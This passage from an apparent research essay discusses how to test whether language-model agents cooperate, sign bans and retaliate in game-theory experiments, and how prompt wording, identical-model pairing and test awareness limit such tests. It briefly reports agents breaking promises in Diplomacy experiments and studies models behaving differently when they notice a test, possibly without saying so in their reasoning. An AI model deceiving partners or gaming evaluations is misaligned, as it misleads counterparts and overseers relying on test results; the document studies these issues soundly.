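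The second game of the test, in which the threats protect both agents, is also missing. The nearest evidence comes from another condition in *CoopEval*, in which the same agents met repeatedly and could answer defection with defection. They averaged 0.59, compared with 0.07 when they met once and couldn't retaliate. This suggests that the possibility of punishment supports cooperation between language models, as it does between people. But repetition also gives agents time to learn about each other. And nobody offered them the chance to give up retaliation, so we don't know whether they would have made that mistake.

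No study gave agents spiteful aims and then offered them an agreement. The agents that broke promises in the Diplomacy experiments did so to gain an advantage, and a partner that always proposes to defect may be stubborn rather than spiteful. Studies also haven't tested whether a stronger agent refuses a ban without payment but accepts it for the predicted payment, or whether language models keep to a ban when the penalty for breaking it is too small to deter them.

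An experimenter with a small budget could begin with the first two games and compare talk alone with talk plus a ban. With 90 pairs per cell, this takes 360 pairs. If the calculations are right, most agents should sign when e = 1 and refuse when e = 4. The last two games matter more for a company that expects to face stronger or hostile opponents.

### How far such tests can be trusted

The wording of a prompt can affect cooperation as much as an agreement does. In Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma scenarios, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 75 percent of cases, and two copies of GPT-5.2 in 59 percent. *CoopEval* gave the same models explicit payoffs and instructions to maximise their own points, and they nearly always defected when they had no way to make an agreement.

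Cobben and colleagues also varied the presentation of the games. When they added numerical payoffs to the stories about prisoner's dilemmas and chicken, the share of best outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models defected in about 91 percent of cases. In games where the players only had to pick the same option, shuffling the order of the options lowered success by 10.5 percentage points.

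One explanation is that the models recognise a textbook game and give the textbook answer. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this may be because the game is simple or because it appears so often in the training data. Another explanation is that the stories lead a model to give weight to people whom the payoffs leave out, such as the civilians whom autonomous weapons might kill. The model would then be playing a different game from the one the experimenter solved, so the predictions about who should sign would no longer apply.

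The launch-and-sue game is less familiar, which helps with the first problem. To reduce both problems, the experimenter can change e from 1 to 4 while keeping the story and wording the same. An agent that responds to the payoffs should switch from signing to refusing, while an agent that responds to the word "ban" will sign both times. The experimenter should also repeat the test with a neutral name for the ban and with the options in a different order.

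Models may behave better if they know they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they had noticed the test and changed their behaviour to pass it. The checking model found such signs in 0.34 percent of cases on average, and in no more than 2 percent for any one model. This evidence is reassuring but incomplete, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Chupilkin likewise warns against treating a model's stated reasons as a direct view of how it decides.

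Testing with pairs of identical models is another weakness, since two copies are more likely to make matching choices. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of best outcomes was 6 points lower, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. A company can't assume that its agent will negotiate with a copy of itself, so most of its test pairs should combine different models.

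The tests also go out of date. Cobben and colleagues reran 13 of their 15 models and found similar results, but the providers had withdrawn the other two. Most of the games lasted no more than a dozen rounds, with options the experimenter had listed in advance. The experimenter would have to leave some harmful options out of the ban to find out whether agents that have given up lawsuits turn to substitutes such as a price war.
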